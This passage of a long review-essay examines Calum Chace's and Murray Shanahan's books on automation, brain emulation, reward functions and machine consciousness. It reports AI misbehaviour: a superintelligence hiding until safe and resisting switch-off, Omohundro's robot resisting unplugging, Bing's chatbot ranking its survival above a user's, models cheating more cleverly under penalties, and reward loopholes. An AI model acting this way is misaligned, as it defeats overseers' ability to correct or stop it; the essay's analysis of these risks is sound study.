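5. A richer economy will still create new kinds of work, but machines will do that too.
6. Most people will then have to get their income from something other than a job.

Most economists disagree with him at the fifth step. They say automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves customers with money to spend on other things that somebody has to produce. They call the contrary view the Luddite fallacy, after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. Chace accepts that automation has caused no lasting unemployment so far. But he thinks this is a poor guide to the future, because earlier machines mostly replaced muscle and people could move to jobs that needed thought. When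 he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human* (2025), he used the fate of horses, which had only muscle to offer, as a warning of what happens to workers with nothing left to sell. David Wood, who presents a podcast with Chace, writes in *Disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify, or enhance* (2024) that the old advice to get on a bike and look for work elsewhere will no longer be enough.

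Economists often reply that people will keep the jobs that need creativity or empathy. Chace answers that most jobs need little creativity and that machines can be somewhat creative. His example is a DeepMind program that found a new way to win at Pong, though the famous case is Breakout, where the program learned to tunnel behind the wall of bricks. He doubts that machines can feel empathy but says they fake it very well, and mentions Paro, a robotic baby seal that patients adore.

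Chace's evidence against relying on new kinds of jobs is less convincing. He says that 80% of today's American job categories existed in 1900 and that 90% of Americans work in jobs that existed then. But the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 41% in 1900 to 4% in 1970. If his figures are right, most of that labour must have gone into occupations that already existed in 1900 and then grew. This weakens the case for counting on jobs that nobody has imagined yet, but it also supports the economists' broader claim that people whose old jobs disappear find other work in a growing economy.

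### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, the economist who doubted that one AI project could outpace the world, agrees with Chace that machines will eventually put most people out of work, but disagrees about when. In *On Economic Singularity*, he quotes three premises from Chace's second book: that machines can in principle do the tasks in our jobs, that they are approaching or passing us at handling images and language, and that they are improving exponentially. He then asks why all three could not have been true for centuries already.

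The question is fair, because exponential growth can be fast or slow. Something that doubles every 18 months, as Chace says computing power does, grows about a millionfold in 30 years, while something that doubles every ten years grows eightfold. Hanson adds that technology can progress exponentially while the rate of job losses stays fairly constant. In the passage Hanson quotes, Chace says only that the premises make mass unemployment "at least possible", which is a much weaker claim than that most people will lose their jobs within a few decades.

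Chace had relied on a forecast from May 2015 by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, that machines would show common sense within a decade. Hanson offered Chace 50-to-1 odds against it, staking $5,000 to Chace's $100. That decade is over. *The Economic Singularity discussion paper and questions*, a paper on Chace's website that describes the world of mid-2026, gives the lack of common sense as the main reason AI has not yet taken people's jobs. Hanson would have won by that account. Odds of 50 to 1 still look too long, given how much everyday knowledge language models now have.

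Chace expected mass unemployment to cut spending so much that the economy would shrink and governments would have to act. Hanson replied that an economy can do fine while the typical person gets poorer, as long as average demand keeps growing. If Hanson is right, Chace could not count on economic failure to force anyone to share the wealth.

### The job market in 2026

The best recent evidence is about young workers, and it is mixed. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Erik Brynjolfsson also co-wrote *The Second Machine Age*. Chace recommended the book to Roell in 2015 while rejecting its forecast that full employment could continue.

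Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen, according to the Banque de France in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else probably caused at least part of the decline.

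The American and French results are what we would expect if AI had begun to replace beginners. They don't show the fifth step of Chace's argument, in which people shut out of one kind of work look for another and find that machines have taken it too, because a gap in one group of jobs doesn't show where the missing workers went. There has been no widespread loss of jobs, as the economists predicted, but Chace also predicted this for the current stage, since his three decades run until 2045.

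The discussion paper says the largest economies are close to full employment and explains this by saying that the transition has not started. It adds that there was no data on international air travel in 1908 either. That is true, but the same was true of the many inventions of 1908 that never caught on. If the change comes as suddenly as the paper predicts, employment figures will give little warning, but until then they can't count as evidence for the prediction.

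### What to do about superintelligence

Chace rejects a ban on AI research. Nobody can tell in advance which work will lead to human-level AI, so a ban would have to cover much useful research. He also argues that a ban would be unenforceable, because a better AI is worth too much to any company or army, and because falling prices would eventually put the necessary computers within reach of hobbyists. The point about hobbyists looks weaker now that training a leading system takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to count, but the rivalry he describes has grown.

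Chace is more open to delay. He suggests waiting a decade or two for a "Sputnik moment", when everyone can see that human-level AI is close, and banning further work then if Friendly AI is not ready. By that time researchers might know which lines of work to stop, which would answer his first objection to a ban. His second objection would be stronger, because the prize would be so near, and the real Sputnik started a race. Chace also says that a superintelligence would hide until it had secured its own safety, in which case the warning might never come.

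Chace has little faith in controlling a superintelligence by force or by rules. He calls it folly to assume that we could just switch the machine off, and compares people facing a superintelligence with internet access to the Amish facing the US Army. His objections to Asimov's laws differ from Barrat's. A robot that must prevent all harm would never finish calculating the consequences of each act, because they extend indefinitely into the future. Fixed rules would also tie everyone to the moral ideas of the twenty-first century.

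The remaining option, and the one Chace keeps, is to make the machine friendly, though he acknowledges that this is hard. He told Roell that a superintelligence instructed to make everyone happy might strap us into little coffins, feed us through tubes and stimulate the pleasure centres of our brains for ever. A goal such as human wellbeing is no safer, since people disagree about what it is and most of us have conflicting desires. Chace proposes no technical solution, but he wants more money, more good researchers and a wider public debate.

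He arrives at this option largely by ruling out the others, which does not show that it can work. His positive evidence is that people have solved problems that once looked hopeless and have lived through decades of nuclear danger. But he concedes that we survived the Cold War more by luck than by ingenuity, and names Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who departed from procedure in 1962 and 1983 and may have prevented a nuclear war.

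In *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence*, an episode of their podcast, Chace and Wood (2023) list four possible outcomes: Cease, Control, Catastrophe and Consent. The notes that London Futurists published with the episode describe stopping as more credible than it had seemed a few years earlier, and control as apparently impossible if the machine has a will of its own. Either would also have to last for ever. The remaining hope is Consent, in which a superintelligence that nobody controls accepts us of its own accord. Under the Friendly AI of 2015, by contrast, people were to choose the machine's goals before it existed.

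### Fiction and the later work

Chace published *Pandora's Brain*, a thriller about the first conscious machine, earlier in 2015. Danaylov (2016), in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*, treats the two books as companions. Chace uses fiction to make large changes feel real, as he does with Julia's day. He admits that fiction has limits, and told Roell that he would love to write about the life of a superintelligent creature but isn't clever enough, just as an ant couldn't write about the inner life of a person.

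Chace published *The Economic Singularity* in 2016. He later published a second thriller, *Pandora's Oracle*, and co-founded the Economic Singularity Foundation, a think tank on the future of jobs whose members wrote the collection *Stories from 2045*. He also co-founded Conscium, a company that checks AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for people) before they do damage. The 2026 podcast Future Around & Find Out introduces him as an "apocaloptimist" who thinks full automation could be the best or the worst thing that ever happens to humanity.

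His dates have moved closer, and the discussion paper predicts full automation this decade or in the 2030s. In 2015 Chace thought Americans would accept a basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen, once most of them had no prospect of a job. He thought it would not be enough, because the few who owned the machines might use new technology to turn themselves into something like a separate species. According to the paper, though, governments probably could not afford a basic income at all while goods still cost what they do. During the Covid pandemic, which the paper treats as a trial run, governments managed to support millions of people who could not work, but ran up debts that they could not have kept adding to for long. So the plan depends on machines making the necessities of life almost free.

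The book's central section is a story set in 2033. Several companies release agents that can do any task a person can, and within months machines have replaced people in most jobs in the developed world. The story makes a sudden change easy to picture, but it also lets Chace settle the hardest political questions by choosing what happens. One owner fights regulation, but only the people on his payroll support him, and two others give their companies to their governments.

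The agents in the story also match Chace's definition of human-level AI, and they improve themselves continuously. In 2015 he expected such a machine to become a superintelligence within weeks or months. Yet a year after the agents' release, no superintelligence has appeared, and people are still arguing about how to share the wealth. If his 2015 view was right, the second singularity would arrive before they had dealt with the first.

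## Murray Shanahan's The Technological Singularity: two routes to human-level AI

Shanahan sets no date for human-level AI in *The Technological Singularity*, whereas Chace guessed that it would arrive in the second half of this century. Shanahan's aim, according to Penguin Random House's website, was "not to make predictions but rather to investigate a range of scenarios". He considers two ways engineers could build human-level AI, either by copying a brain neuron by neuron or by designing an artificial mind from scratch.

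### Scenarios without dates

Shanahan warns against giving the impression that human-level AI is just around the corner, and also against supposing that it will never happen. The first warning was good advice in 2015, but if he is right that human-level AI is possible, it was bound to go out of date eventually. Now that Christiano expects AI to take over AI research within a year or two, it is much less clear that people who think human-level AI is near are mistaken.

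Shanahan told Imperial College London that people needed to start talking about human-level AI "even if it's decades away", because so much would change. Chace argued for preparation on similar grounds. A book of scenarios with no dates is hard to prove wrong, but readers can check much of Shanahan's reasoning now, because many of his claims are about what would follow if people built a certain machine.

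Reviewers disagree about how far he keeps to his aim. John Wyatt wrote in 2020 that Shanahan predicts AI at roughly the level of a mouse in the near term. The physicist Sidney Perkowitz, in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* (2016), found little reason in Shanahan's book to expect superintelligence in our lifetime. Both could be right, because mouse-level AI would still be far from superintelligence.

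### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation depends on the premise that physical processes in the brain determine what people do. Perkowitz quotes Shanahan's view that there are "no causal mysteries, no missing links" between what we see and hear and what we do and say. If so, a machine that reproduced those processes would also reproduce the behaviour. Perkowitz accepts this but points out that it leaves the sense of self unexplained.

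One reader's notes on the book, *Whole brain emulation*, give Shanahan's three stages:

1. **Mapping.** Researchers record the neurons of one particular brain, and the connections between them, in very fine detail.
2. **Simulation.** A computer works out the electrical and chemical activity of all those neurons in real time. It could use the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes as charged particles flow through it.
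3. **Embodiment.** Engineers connect the simulation to a robot, or to a virtual body in a simulated world, so that it receives signals like those from the senses and sends out signals like those to the muscles.

No map would be perfect, and Shanahan accepts that small errors would make the simulated neurons' activity drift away from that of the originals. He argues that if the errors were small enough, an outside observer couldn't tell the difference. That is plausible if it means the copy would behave as the original typically would, but less plausible if it means the copy would make the same decision every time, since a tiny difference could change a close decision. This hardly matters for human-level AI, which only requires the copy to be as capable as a person.

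Shanahan starts with a mouse because its brain is a much smaller one to emulate. According to *Research Report* (2025), a survey of brain emulation, an adult mouse has about 70 million neurons and an adult human has about 86 billion, roughly 1,200 times as many.

A busy neuron fires every few milliseconds, and between two spikes an ordinary 3 GHz desktop processor can perform more than ten million operations. Following one neuron's voltage for that long takes hundreds of operations. If it takes 300, a mouse brain's 70 million neurons need 21 billion operations, or about 2,000 desktop processors. By the same rough estimate, a human brain would need about 2.6 million processors. Both figures leave out the connections between neurons, which would add much more work. Titan, the most powerful computer of 2012, had 18,688 graphics processors, each able to do many calculations at once. Shanahan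 therefore thought that the best machines of the mid-2010s could simulate a whole mouse brain, if a fairly coarse level of detail was enough and somebody had the map.

Shanahan expected a working emulation of a mouse brain to "kick-start progress toward human-level AI", as Perkowitz reports. Researchers would enlarge it to billions of neurons and add parts that mice lack, such as modules for language. Better hardware would help with the enlargement, but researchers would have to design the language modules themselves, which requires some knowledge of how brains handle language. Emulation is attractive because engineers can copy what they don't understand, and they would lose that advantage as soon as they had to add something new. They could avoid this problem by mapping a human brain directly, but it has 1,200 times as many neurons. Shanahan recognises that his argument relies on breakthroughs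 he can't specify.

Power is another obstacle. The average woman's brain occupies 1,130 cubic centimetres and runs on 20 watts. Tianhe-2, the most powerful supercomputer of 2013, filled 720 square metres and drew 24 megawatts. If simulating a mouse's brain took all of Tianhe-2, simulating a human brain would take about 29 gigawatts, the output of roughly thirty large nuclear reactors.

Shanahan suggests neuromorphic hardware as a remedy, meaning chips whose parts physically behave like neurons. A conventional chip calculates a neuron's voltage, switching transistors thousands of times to track it for a few milliseconds. In an analog neuromorphic chip, the voltage in a circuit rises and falls as a neuron's does, so the chip doesn't have to calculate it and needs much less power. The term is now broader, and *Duplicating the Brain* also applies it to digital chips designed for parallel work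 and chips that mix digital and analog parts.

At the time, *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* predicted that some neuromorphic systems would run billions of neurons in real time within three to four years. But most of the progress that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* came from graphics processors, the chips also used to train today's AI. A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. For a mammal's brain, the main hardware limits are now memory and the speed of the links between chips.

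### Brain maps and emulations in 2026

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fruit fly that went through all three of Shanahan's stages. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how its 139,255 neurons, wired like those of a real fly, made a virtual body walk, turn and groom its antennae. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold, which is much cruder than the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Much of a fly's behaviour therefore seems to depend on its wiring. But the simulation has no rules for changing the strength of the connections, so the fly can't form memories, and a brain that can't learn is a poor starting point for human-level AI.

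Researchers have got further in mapping the fruit fly's brain than in simulating it. They completed a map of a female's brain in 2024, and in September 2026 a team from the Janelia Research Campus and Google finished one of a male's, with more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

Shanahan was right that computers would be ready to simulate a mouse-sized brain before anyone had mapped one. In November 2025 the Allen Institute (2025) announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, the brain's outer layer, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has almost ten million neurons, about a seventh of the animal's total, and 26 billion connections. Its wiring can't be an exact copy of any real mouse's, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

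| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring map | Most advanced simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | yes, since 1986 | reproduces some behaviours in a virtual body |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | yes, female (2024) and male (2026) | walks and grooms in a virtual body but can't learn |
| Mouse | 70 million | no | the cortex, with almost 10 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | no | nearly full size, with greatly simplified neurons |

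Mapping brains has become far cheaper. The original worm map cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost per neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030, which would reduce the total to $70 million for a mouse and $86 billion for a human.

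Most of the expense comes from checking the map. Software traces each neuron through thousands of images, and people then correct its mistakes. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse map would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for the human checking, and could take 17 years. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who also worked on the 2025 report, estimates that it would take about five years and cost about $100 million. One reason for the lower estimate is PATHFINDER, a Google program that can check about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue an hour. A mouse brain is about 440 cubic millimetres, so checking it at that rate would take 6.5 million hours. If one copy of the program can keep up that pace, 150 copies running day and night would finish in five years. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate of another 10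 to 15 years for the mouse. Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer.

Even a perfect map of which neurons connect would mostly lack the molecular detail that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. To fill that gap, researchers need recordings from the living brain. Mapping destroys the brain, so they have to make the recordings first, and they very rarely have both from the same animal. Nobody has recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons at once in any species. Shanahan's three stages don't include recording, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future. They also say that nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs. Shanahan's estimate for the mouse depended on the answer, since a coarse simulation takes far less computing than one that follows individual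 molecules.

### Engineering a mind from scratch

Engineers might also reach human-level AI without copying a brain. Techietonics' *Book Review The Technological Singularity by Murray Shanahan* describes this design as combining machine learning and optimisation. The learning part builds a model of the world that gives the probability of different outcomes. The optimising part looks for the action that will do best according to a reward function, which scores each outcome. The system repeats this process, refining its model and its choices.

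For each possible action *a*, the system works out the expected reward,

E(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × R(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability that outcome *o* will follow the action, R(*o*) is the reward for that outcome, and the sum covers every outcome. It then chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot has to deliver a tray of cups and can either cross a wet floor or take a longer way round. Its model gives it an 80% chance of crossing safely, which is worth 10 points, and a 20% chance of dropping the tray, which costs 30. The expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. The long way is slower but certain to succeed, and is worth 7, so the robot goes round. With different scores it might have risked the cups, and Shanahan gives a good deal of attention to reward functions that go wrong.

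The formula is short, but in 2015 nobody could apply it to everyday life. One Goodreads reader's detailed summary of Shanahan mentions several obstacles. Existing programs could improve themselves only in narrow fields. Learning systems also faced the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of quantities a system has to track. Three quantities with ten possible values each give 1,000 situations, and a hundred give 10¹⁰⁰. No system could experience more than a tiny fraction of these, so it has to generalise from the ones it has met. Many-layered neural networks looked promising, but they needed enormous computing power.

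AI companies later supplied that power, and the most important result was the large language model. Developers build one by training a neural network to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Shanahan joined Google's DeepMind in 2017, according to his biography at Imperial College London. In *Large Language Models*, he writes that the success of these systems surprised nearly everyone, even people in the field. OpenAI's GPT-3 got his attention in 2020 because it could continue a pattern after a user showed it a few examples. He says he would not have expected next-word prediction to produce that ability, even with a very large amount of text.

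The learning half of the 2015 design describes language models fairly well. A network that predicts text accurately has to learn a lot about the world it describes, and human writing turned out to cover an enormous range of situations. The other half fits less well, because a chatbot answering a question does not normally calculate the expected reward of every possible reply. Developers do train language models with rewards, but mostly to change the network before anyone uses it.

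Shanahan did discuss assistants like Siri that run on large remote computers, and today's chatbots are closer to those than to a robot with an emulated brain. But another Goodreads reader complained in 2019 that Shanahan gives more pages to emulating mouse brains than to AI unlike the human mind. In hindsight that was the wrong balance, though few people in 2015 would have done better.

Shanahan told Imperial College London that nobody knew whether human-level AI would be human-like or "an alien sort of intelligence". An emulated brain would presumably be human-like, and one designed from scratch could be very strange. Language models fall between the two, because engineers train them on human writing but don't copy any neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how a language model differs from an emulation with the example of a model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's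 style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

Engineered AI is now so far ahead that emulation is unlikely to reach human level first. Some people still hope that emulation could help make AI safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers whether emulations could reduce the risks while human-level AI and superintelligence are being developed. Schons began his research with a similar hope, that AI with human patterns of thought might share human values, but AI has advanced so quickly that he is now less certain.

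### From human level to superintelligence

According to Perkowitz, Shanahan believes that human-level AI would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence. His argument begins with the advantages a digital mind would have over a person of equal ability. It would need no food and little or no sleep. It could also think faster, as Chace argued from the speed of electronic signals, and engineers could copy it as often as they liked. Shanahan adds that they could give an emulated brain the benefit of caffeine without side effects, and adjust it in ways no real drug could.

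The gains from working nonstop, thinking faster and being copied multiply together. Someone who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, while a machine that never stops works 8,760, or about 4.4 times as many. If it also thinks ten times faster, it does about 44 years of human work in one year, and a thousand copies would do about 44,000. In practice the gain would be smaller, because experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, and because the copies would all start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

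All of this produces more work, but not necessarily better ideas. Three years before his book came out, Shanahan (2012) argued in *Satori Before Singularity* that a truly superior AI must be more than human-level AI made faster, larger or more numerous. Language models are evidence for his view. They can already work without sleep, write faster than any person and run as many copies at once, but those advantages alone have not made them superintelligent.

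Shanahan therefore needs self-improvement to complete the argument. Perkowitz quotes him explaining that engineers who build intelligence are building "the very thing doing the engineering", which can then start to improve itself. Extra speed and copies matter mainly because they provide a large workforce for that job. This is Good's argument again, open to the same doubt about diminishing returns. In his book, Yampolskiy looks for formal limits to self-improvement.

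An AI designed from scratch could study the methods its makers used. An emulated scientist might understand its own brain no better than neuroscientists understand ours, because its makers would have copied the brain without working out how it thinks. But unlike a human neuroscientist, it could copy itself, change a few thousand connections in the copy, test the result and go back to the original if the change made things worse. With enough attempts it might find improvements that it could not have designed. It would also be experimenting on minds like its own, and Shanahan takes seriously the possibility that they could suffer.

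## Shanahan on reward, consciousness and the status of machines

Whether a human-level AI was human-like or alien would affect how safe it was and how people ought to treat it.

### Human-like and alien minds

Writers on AI risk, including Barrat, often warn against anthropomorphism. In *Minds Like Ours*, a talk summary on CSER's website, Shanahan points out that this warning applies only to AI engineered from first principles, which would pursue its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could redesign itself. But developers could try to make an AI human-like as well as human-level, most obviously by basing its architecture on the brain.

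On this view, the kind of mind matters more for safety than the level of intelligence. A patient can trust a surgeon without understanding surgery, because the patient knows roughly what surgeons want and what they would refuse to do. We would not know these things about an alien machine. Even if it were no more intelligent than a person, it might choose a method no person would consider.

But understanding a mind does not make it harmless. People understand tyrants and swindlers fairly well and are still harmed by them, and a human-like machine that could copy itself would have opportunities no tyrant has had. A brain-like machine also might not stay human-like. Shanahan imagines engineers adjusting the reward function of a "designer brain" to produce "a willing intellectual slave" that wants only to work, which he says many corporations would consider the perfect employee. Each such adjustment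 makes the machine less like the people whose motives we understand.

Making a machine human-like might make it safe, but building it could be wrong, because a machine capable of empathy may also be capable of suffering. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness* (2025), the interviewer suggested that people might need to think twice about turning conscious machines off, and Shanahan replied that they might need to think twice about turning them on.

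### Moral constraints in a reward function

The designers of an alien machine could not rely on fellow feeling, so they would have to put any limits on its behaviour into its reward function. Shanahan considers adding moral constraints, giving any action that breaks one an "overwhelmingly negative value". A machine that maximises reward would then never break a constraint unnecessarily. He adds that this is surprisingly difficult.

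Suppose a machine runs a farm. It scores each plan by the size of the harvest and subtracts a million points if the plan would poison anyone, but it has no penalty for any other harm.

| Plan | Harvest | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray a pesticide that poisons the neighbours | 100 | 1,000,000 | −999,900 |
| Pump so much water that a village's wells run dry | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Plant a hardier crop | 60 | 0 | 60 |

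The machine picks the second plan. The constraint prevents any poisoning, but the designers never thought of the wells. They could add wells to the list, but a more capable machine would consider many more plans, and the best-scoring one might do some other harm they had not foreseen. Christiano describes a similar problem, in which models learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

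The designers might instead forbid harm of any kind. But planting the hardier crop means driving tractors, and suppose that this carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone. The expected reward is now

60 − 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = −40.

Doing nothing scores zero, so the machine leaves the tractors in the shed. With any penalty below 600,000 points it would work again, but it would also injure someone deliberately if it found a plan that gained more points than the penalty took away. A more capable machine is more likely to find such a plan.

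A still broader ban could also count harm that the machine fails to prevent. Someone will get hurt whatever the machine does, so a flat penalty takes the same million points from every plan, including doing nothing. The ranking of plans then stays the same as it would be without the penalty, and the machine goes back to spraying the pesticide. Shanahan's word "unnecessarily" allows sensible exceptions, but someone would have to define necessity precisely enough for a machine to calculate it.

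### Suffering, copying and rights

In *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Shanahan divides consciousness into several attributes. They include a sense of purpose, awareness of the world, awareness of oneself, the capacity to suffer, and cognitive integration, which means applying all one's perceptions, memories and skills to a situation. Healthy people have all of these, but a machine might have only some.

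Shanahan argues that human-level intelligence requires awareness of the world, because nothing without language would count as having such intelligence, and people use language mainly to talk about things they can all perceive. But he sees no obvious reason why it should require suffering, since we can easily imagine a machine that does all the intellectual work of a person "coldly and without feeling". The capacity to suffer is what matters most for rights, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham said of animals. A machine could therefore be as intelligent as a person without having a claim to be treated like one.

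Language models have made the first part of this argument less secure, because they became fluent largely by learning from text, without perceiving most of the things people talk about. Shanahan himself raises a doubt about the second part. Animals suffer partly when something prevents them from getting what they need. A human-level AI would presumably have many goals, and someone could frustrate all of them. He does not know whether we should call that suffering in a machine that can't feel pain. He suspects we won't find out until such machines are a familiar part of life, when it may be "too late to change our minds" about creating them. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, similarly predicts in *AI and Consciousness* that we will manufacture thousands or millions of disputably conscious systems before we know whether they are conscious.

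The willing slave is a difficult case for the idea that suffering is the frustration of goals. It wants only to work, so nothing frustrates it as long as it has work. Many people would still think it wrong to create a mind that wants only to serve. If they are right, we would owe machines more than freedom from suffering.

Shanahan also asks whether a machine capable of moral judgment should answer for its actions, and how much freedom it should have. Responsibility and rights might not go together. A machine without feelings might know that fraud is wrong, so a court could blame it, but punishment would mean little to it. A machine that suffered but had no grasp of right and wrong would be more like an animal, which has a claim to protection but no responsibility. Shanahan expects economic and political pressure and scientific curiosity to push people towards building human-level AI, which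 might lead them to grant legal personhood to a class of machines.

Copying makes the status of machines harder to settle. Shanahan asks how a brain-inspired AI would feel about being copied if it knew that some of the copies would later be destroyed. Copying would also cause legal problems, because the law normally deals with people who each have one body and one history. If a machine committed a fraud and its owner then made a thousand copies, every copy would remember committing the crime, and it is unclear whether there would be a thousand culprits or one. If deleting a conscious machine were illegal, anyone with enough computers could create a thousand new dependants in an afternoon. Shanahan leaves these questions open and proposes no legal code for machines.

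### A superior mind without a self

His 2012 paper, *Satori Before Singularity*, asks what a mind better than ours would be like. (Satori is the Zen Buddhist term for enlightenment.) Shanahan's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To investigate the world, a creature must be able to distinguish how things seem from how they are.
2. A creature that can do this can also suspect, as the philosopher René Descartes did, that everything it perceives is an illusion. The only thing it can't doubt is its own thinking.
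3. It then comes to see itself as a self cut off from the world. This leads to philosophical puzzles that no evidence can settle, and sharpens its anxiety about its own survival.
4. People rarely if ever get beyond this stage, because evolution shaped the brain to protect the individual. A larger or faster brain of the same kind would have the same limitation.
5. A machine has no such ancestry, so it might overcome the division between self and world.
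6. It would then have no reason to reproduce or modify itself, and the intelligence explosion would stop.

To make the fifth step plausible, Shanahan borrows some imaginary creatures from the philosopher John Campbell. They are intelligent but often split in two, like amoebas, and merge with one another. He gives them quiet periods between these events, since a creature that kept splitting could not finish a train of thought. They could still do science, but "I" would refer only to whoever existed between one split and the next, and they would have little reason to worry about survival. Software could live this way more easily than animals, because a computer can copy, divide and join memories.

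The sixth step is the weakest. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because an unplugged robot wins no games. It can do this without fearing death or believing that it has a separate self, as long as it knows which machine is playing. Shanahan leaves that knowledge intact. In a footnote, he explains that he means only the metaphysical idea of a self, which he distinguishes from the practical ability to tell self from other. An enlightened machine that still had a goal would therefore still have a reason to protect and improve itself.

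Shanahan discusses Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. He suggests that real creativity may require huge numbers of processes to run in parallel and combine to deal with one problem, as they do in the brain. In his view, it would be natural to regard anything organised this way as capable of suffering. If it could also reflect on its condition, it would want to be free of suffering, and so would try to give up its sense of self.

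Each part of this reply is a conjecture. Shanahan also concedes that powerful and destructive machines might never reach enlightenment, and that a machine might improve itself long before reaching it. He has at most described one possible superintelligence, and has not shown that it would arrive before a dangerous one. He told Bi that the paper was "slightly bonkers", and he says he did not intend to make a prediction.

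In *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*, an overview of his work, Shanahan says that his paper on enlightened machines received little attention and that for years he passed it off as philosophical fun. He now has a new reason to value it. Language models learn to play characters from what people have written, and in science fiction AI very often turns against its makers. He thinks that descriptions of enlightened machines in the training data would be "no bad thing". They might help even if his argument for such machines is wrong.

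### Role play and unfamiliar minds

The contrast between human-like and alien machines works best if a machine's behaviour reflects its design, so language models don't fit it neatly. Shanahan avoided writing about consciousness for several years after joining DeepMind, then returned to the subject because of language models.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan argued that we should be wary of saying that language models believe things, because a simple chatbot has no way to check its words against the world and correct them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an actor improvising a part, using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot picks no object at the start and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user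 gives up, it names an object that fits those answers, and it may name a different one if the user regenerates the reply. In the same way, the paper argues, a chatbot never commits itself to a single character, and each exchange only narrows the range of characters it might be playing.

This offered an explanation for some alarming conversations. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that, if forced to choose, it would probably put its own survival before theirs. The chatbot's training data was full of people who fear death and of fictional machines that fight back, so it could easily play such a part. Shanahan and his co-authors wrote that there was "no-one at home" but did not find this very reassuring. If a chatbot playing a swindler can send emails, its victims lose real money. Likewise, a machine that only acts out a wish to survive could be as dangerous as one that has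 it, which is further reason to doubt that a mind without a self would be safe.

They were writing mainly about models trained only to predict text. They said it was unclear how well the comparison would hold for models trained further with rewards, and they cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which some such training made models express more desire for self-preservation. If Christiano is right that this kind of training leads models to pursue high scores, a model may keep that aim whichever character it plays.

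Shanahan addressed consciousness directly in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that a word like "conscious" gets its meaning from how people use it in their shared lives, so what we say about a creature's consciousness can rest only on its behaviour and the mechanisms that produce it. His example is the octopus, which people came to regard as sentient without direct access to its mind. Scientists studied its behaviour and nervous system, and divers spent years watching it. A review of the evidence concluded with high confidence that octopuses met seven of eight criteria for sentience, and the British Parliament recognised them as sentient in 2022.

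The same process could work for machines, provided people could meet them in a shared world and watch them act with a purpose. He thinks chatbots aren't even candidates, because they have no bodies. A robot controlled by a language model might be a candidate, and so might a character in a virtual world that handled objects to achieve its own goals. If a machine behaved so strangely that nobody could make any sense of it, the word "conscious" would not apply.

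The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he holds that whether something is conscious is a matter of fact, which social consensus does not determine. If everyone had studied a machine thoroughly and agreed that it felt nothing, Seth could say that it might still be in pain. Shanahan would say that new evidence might change people's minds, but that if it didn't, there would be nothing left for them to be wrong about. That is hard to accept about pain, which doesn't seem to depend on anyone else's opinion. Shanahan regards this reaction as a remnant of Descartes's division between an inner and an outer world.

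A year later he was more willing to imagine what consciousness without a body might be like. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), he asks whether a chatbot's "I" refers to the trained model, the process running on the company's computers, or a single conversation. Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*, is holding 8,316 other conversations and knows about all of them. The chatbots he had in mind could not know about their other conversations, because each one ran separately. Users can also copy a conversation, edit it, merge it with another and continue it with a different model, which is close to the life of Campbell's creatures.

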